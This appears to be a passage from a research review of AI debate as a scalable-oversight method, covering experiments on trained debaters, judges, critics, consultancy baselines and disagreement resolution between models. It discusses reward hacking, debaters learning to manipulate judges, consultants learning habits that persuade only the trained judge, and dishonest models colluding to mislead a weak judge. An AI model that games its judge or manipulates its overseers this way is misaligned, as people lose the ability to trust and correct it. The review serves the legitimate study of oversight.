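Training made the debaters more persuasive, and best-of-N selection made them more persuasive still. The 4.6-point rise in accuracy came from training the judge, because each figure in the table combines results from debaters of all strengths. With any one version of the judge, stronger debaters did not strongly affect accuracy. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited ability was the likely reason. The blind judge also scored 67%, which left less room for debate to improve accuracy than in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where judges scored 48% without the story.

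### A judge trained on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues first corrected the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, for overconfidence and for agreeing too readily with consultants. Overconfidence was a problem for training because the judge's probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, which made it hard to tell which of two speeches was better.

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. The judge learned to predict the verdicts and confidence of the people who had read those transcripts, not the correct answers. About 10% of the verdicts were wrong, but a supervisor could use this method on questions without an answer key. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate and better calibrated on transcripts it had not seen. Its confidence was best calibrated when taken from the probability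 it assigned to each debater's name, so they used that instead of the percentage it wrote down.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta that is much less capable than the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. The judge's only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. The experiment therefore tests debate training when the judge lacks information, but not when the debaters reason better than the judge.

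### Training the debaters by self-play

Arnesen and colleagues first trained the debaters by imitation, fine-tuning Llama on 564 speeches from human debates and 2,010 from GPT-4-Turbo debates with best-of-32 selection. They trained a separate copy of the model in a similar way on consultancies.

The debater then argued against copies of itself. Each debate had two turns. Both sides wrote their openings without seeing each other's, then wrote a second speech that could answer the first. To find out which speeches worked, the researchers used a method they call branching rollouts:

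1. They pick one side as the target, which writes two versions of its opening. The other side writes one.
2. The debate splits into two branches, one for each version.
3. In each branch, the target writes two versions of its second speech, which produces four complete debates.
4. The judge states its confidence in the target's answer at the end of each debate.

A second speech appears in only one debate, so its score is the judge's confidence at the end of that debate. An opening appears in two, so its score is the average. For example, an opening that leads to confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 scores 0.8. Each set of four debates gives three pairs of speeches to compare, one from the first turn and two from the second. Each side took a turn as the target on 1,252 questions, which produced 7,512 pairs. After a first round of training, the researchers generated another 7,512 pairs with the improved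 debater and trained on all of them, starting again from the model that had learned by imitation.

They trained on these pairs with a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. Standard DPO uses only the information about which text won. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. They converted the two scores, C₁ and C₂, into a target preference for the first speech:

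target preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(C₁ − C₂)))

The constant γ, which was 7 for debate, sets how strongly a difference in confidence affects the target. With scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the target is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)) ≈ 0.80. With scores of 0.61 and 0.60, it is about 0.52, so the model learns almost nothing from a pair the judge could hardly tell apart. Standard DPO would set the target to 1 in both cases.

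The model's own preference has the same form:

model's preference = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ measure how much more likely each speech has become since the start of this stage of training, as the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its original one. The constant β, set at 0.5, limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two preferences, which is lowest when they are equal. For a target of 0.80, they are equal when r₁ − r₂ = 1.4 / 0.5 = 2.8, so the model's odds of writing the first speech instead of the second must rise by a factor of e^2.8, or about 16. A small extra term in the training objective also favours the better speech.

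Using the judge's confidence in training produced better debaters. After one round of training, a variant that used the logarithm of the confidence beat a debater trained with standard DPO 67% of the time, and a variant that used the log-odds beat it 71% of the time. Both lost narrowly to the version in the formula, which uses the confidence directly.

### Accuracy after training

The researchers tested the models on 433 questions from QuALITY's HARD subset. The fully trained debater beat the imitation-trained one in 82.5% of their debates. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, judge accuracy was four percentage points higher for the fully trained model (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge received no further training, so the improvement must have come from the debaters' speeches.

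That p-value probably overstates the certainty. If each model had one independent verdict per question, a four-point difference would have a standard error of almost three points. A much smaller p-value requires many more verdicts, and verdicts on the same 433 questions are not fully independent. The finding also covers only one model family and one kind of question.

Self-play training also made the consultant more persuasive, raising the judge's rate of agreement with it from 36% to about 50%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. Excessive agreement cannot explain this, since a judge that agrees with half of all consultants could in principle be right every time. In a one-turn version of consultancy, accuracy tended to rise with the consultant's skill, but the trend was not statistically significant. The evidence that training consultants doesn't help is therefore weaker than the evidence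 that training debaters does.

### Why debate beat consultancy

In a debate, unlike in a consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, can compare the two directly, and sees each side's response to the other. To separate the effects of these differences, Arnesen and colleagues used two stronger baselines alongside ordinary, or single, consultancy.

In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates one consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. This cancels out any tendency of the judge to agree with the consultant it hears. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a 70% chance of being right after hearing a consultant defend it, and gives the wrong answer 60% after hearing a consultant defend that one. The judge accepts both answers, so its accuracy in single consultancy is 50%. But giving the wrong answer 60% leaves 40% for the correct answer, and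 the average of 70% and 40% is 55%, so the combined result favours the correct answer.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together before giving one verdict. The format differs from debate only in that neither consultant has seen the other's arguments.

The table gives average judge accuracy over all stages of training. When the imitation-trained debater could choose which answer to defend, it picked the correct one 66% of the time. The last two columns separate the questions where it picked correctly from those where it did not.

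| Protocol | All questions | Debater picked the correct answer | Debater picked the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate led single consultancy by nine points. Four of those points come from combining the cases for both answers, and three more come from putting the cases side by side. Only the remaining two can come from rebuttal and any difference in how the models trained, since the researchers trained all the consultants for single consultancy.

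A further experiment suggests that training explains more of the remaining difference between debate and consultancy than rebuttal does. The researchers trained new debaters and consultants for a single turn. Debaters cannot answer each other in one turn, so a debate and a double consultancy look the same to the judge. Judges were equally accurate with both at the start of training. In the second half of training, they were more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant except against the final consultant. Judges were also equally accurate with one-turn and two-turn debates.

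The debaters wrote rebuttals, but these were often formulaic. In one printed debate about why a family is travelling, both debaters begin their second speeches by claiming that the opponent's argument is "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. A model with eight billion parameters may be bad at refutation, but its size is unlikely to fully explain why later rounds did not help, since Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues also found no gain from them with much stronger debaters.

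In the earlier experiments, debaters nearly always knew the correct answer, which left open whether debate works when they don't. The last column of the table bears on this question. Even when the model itself preferred the wrong answer, the judge was right in 65.7% of the debates, and accuracy on these questions rose as the debaters became more skilled. The correct side therefore seems to have an advantage that doesn't depend on the debater believing it. This is encouraging, but the model had not been trained to answer questions, and some of its wrong picks may have been close to random. Debate also led double consultancy by more on these questions, 3.7 points compared with 0.3 on the others.

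### What the models learned

The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitation-trained one. The consultant's quoting fell by 70%, though this was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of what the consultant quoted repeated its first. The judge could not read the story and relied mainly on quotes for information, so this difference may explain why only debate training improved accuracy.

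Training also made the debaters more persuasive to a judge that had played no part in it. Their win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned some habits that persuaded the trained judge but not the untrained one. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent makes such habits less rewarding, because an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one.

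This mechanism differs from the refutation that Irving and colleagues expected. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024), one of the New York University researchers, responded to the worry that rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to manipulate. He said the method has to rely on the other debater to point out manipulation and on the judge to enforce rules of good faith. His team's results provide little support for the first safeguard, because pointing things out hardly affected the verdicts. But they suggest that competition during training can discourage some bad tactics before anyone has to expose them.

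### From accurate verdicts to truthful models

Arnesen and colleagues trained their model to defend whichever answer they assigned. They did not test whether the model became more likely to choose the correct answer on its own. Michael described this as the main gap in the research. He said debate had made supervisors more accurate, but the goal was to use their verdicts to make models more truthful. He expected reaching that goal to need the kind of investment that companies already put into RLHF. He also noted that researchers had hardly studied how a judge should choose between two wrong answers so that the choice still improves the model.

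Training a model on a judge's verdicts can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well with the judge without giving better answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate reduces this problem. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human who scores the answers. Here, a strong model trains on rewards from a weaker judge that stays fixed throughout, and the rewards don't use reference answers. This work is closer to the 2018 proposal than the New York University experiment is, because it aims to improve the strong model and not only the judge's verdicts.

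*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines the step before training, when a judge labels answers as right or wrong. In its experiments on programming problems and visual puzzles, a critic improved the judge's labels for three of the five pairs of models.

The effect on training would depend on which labels changed. The table compares showing the judge only the solution with showing it both the solution and the critic's opening. The last column, the difference between the first two, measures how much the advantage of a right answer over a wrong one would grow if the model earned a reward for each accepted solution.

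| Strong model and judge | Change in right answers accepted | Change in wrong answers accepted | Change in advantage of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +1.8 points | −35.0 points | +36.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +12.3 points | −20.5 points | +32.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +33.3 points | +8.5 points | +24.8 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +0.9 points | +4.5 points | −3.6 points |
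| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +3.4 points | −0.6 points | +4.0 points |

For the first two pairs, the critic mainly stopped the judge from rewarding wrong answers. Like Kenton and colleagues, the researchers consider catching wrong answers especially important for training. The Claude judge, however, rejected many right answers when it had no critic. The critic made it accept many more right answers, but also slightly more wrong ones, for which the model would have been rewarded. The changes for the last two pairs were not statistically significant.

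A second consultant was not an effective substitute for the critic. With the larger Qwen judge, adding one changed macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be chance (p = 0.24). With the small Qwen judge, it lowered the score from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003). The New York University experiment found that a second consultant provides most of debate's benefit, but its consultants had a different task. Arnesen and colleagues assigned them opposite answers, so the judge always saw evidence against each answer. In the programming experiment, each consultant defended its own solution, and neither gave the judge a reason to doubt the other's.

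The size of debate's benefit also depended on how well the judge could check a solution without a critic. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, the score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score after debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's lead shrank from 14 points to about three. The weaker judge with a critic still outscored the stronger judge without one, as scalable oversight requires. The 14-point lead is probably an overestimate, however. With a simpler prompt, the weaker judge scored 0.774 after consultancy and debate's lead was 7.3 points, which the researchers treat as the more robust estimate.

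None of these models was trained on the labels. Elasky and colleagues note that better labels do not guarantee a better or more robust model. They also leave open whether rebuttals, which did not improve the labels, might help during training, for example by giving the model more varied material to learn from.

### Letting the debaters agree

If seeing both sides gives the judge most of the benefit, the two models may not need to compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which the models try to resolve their disagreement. The method draws on human mediation, where a third party helps people settle a dispute instead of choosing a winner.

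Two models answered each question independently, and Jiang and colleagues kept 620 questions on which the models disagreed and one was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its original answer for five turns, which avoided the problem of forcing a model to defend an answer it had not chosen. In disagreement resolution, each model read the other's argument, identified the crux (the premise or step on which they differed), and decided whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker judge then read the transcript and answered the question.

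The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (a larger collection of graduate-level questions) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. No text was hidden from the judges. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Google's small Gemma-3-4B. The table shows average accuracy for both judges on all three datasets.

| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
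| Direct answering | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average. It was ahead in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and dataset, and the lead was statistically significant in eight.

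Debate's score is poor in absolute terms, because one of the two debaters was always right and a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. The large gain over direct answering is also misleading, because the debaters narrowed the choice to two options, while a judge without help had to choose from all of them. Debate did worse than double consultancy in eight of the 12 combinations, so letting the models respond to each other usually made these judges less accurate.

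In disagreement resolution, the weakness is that the judge contributed almost nothing. Each pair of models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and in a check with GPT-4o-mini as judge, it accepted 605 of their 607 joint answers. The method is therefore essentially as accurate as the models are after they have talked. On average, a judge that trusted the stronger model's first answer would have done slightly better, at 64.6%, but a supervisor would need to know which model was stronger.

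A second test makes the result more convincing. The researchers removed questions at random until each model was right about half the time, so always trusting one of them would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59%, compared with 42% for debate, and scored higher in 11 of 12 combinations. The discussions therefore moved the models towards the correct answer more often than away from it. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, where accuracy after disagreement resolution was 34% to 36%. On these questions, the model that started with the correct answer usually abandoned it.

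Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an agreement trap. In the main experiment, more than a third of the discussions ended in one. The models' confidence was little help in detecting these traps, since it was poorly calibrated when the models adopted or kept a wrong answer.

The paper also contains a proof that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the models are well calibrated. Much of this result follows from the proof's assumptions. The proof treats a very weak judge of a debate as a coin toss, so disagreement resolution only has to make the models agree on the truth more than half the time. It guarantees that they do so with a probability of at least 1 − 8β, where β is the average squared error of the less well-calibrated model's confidence. In the experiments, the models could express confidence only as 75%, 50% or 25%. Even a model that was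 always right and always chose 75% would have β = 0.25² = 0.0625, which gives a guarantee of exactly 50%, no better than a coin toss. The proof therefore cannot explain the advantage measured in the experiments.

The advantage also seems to depend on having a weak judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about three points for stronger ones. This fits the programming results, in which judges benefited from a critic only if they could check its objections. But the trend is tentative because it comes from one pair of models and three judges.

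The most important limitation for oversight is that Jiang and colleagues assume the models are trying to find the truth. They argue that a dishonest model would be a similar problem for debate, but the two methods fail differently. In a debate, the judge still hears a case against a false answer, even if it cannot evaluate that case. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model that persuades its partner has in practice persuaded the judge too. Training could make this worse, because if both models were rewarded whenever the judge accepted their joint answer, they would have an incentive to agree on anything plausible, whereas in a debate one side can win only if the other loses. Jiang and colleagues tested their method only on models that were already trained and leave training to future work.
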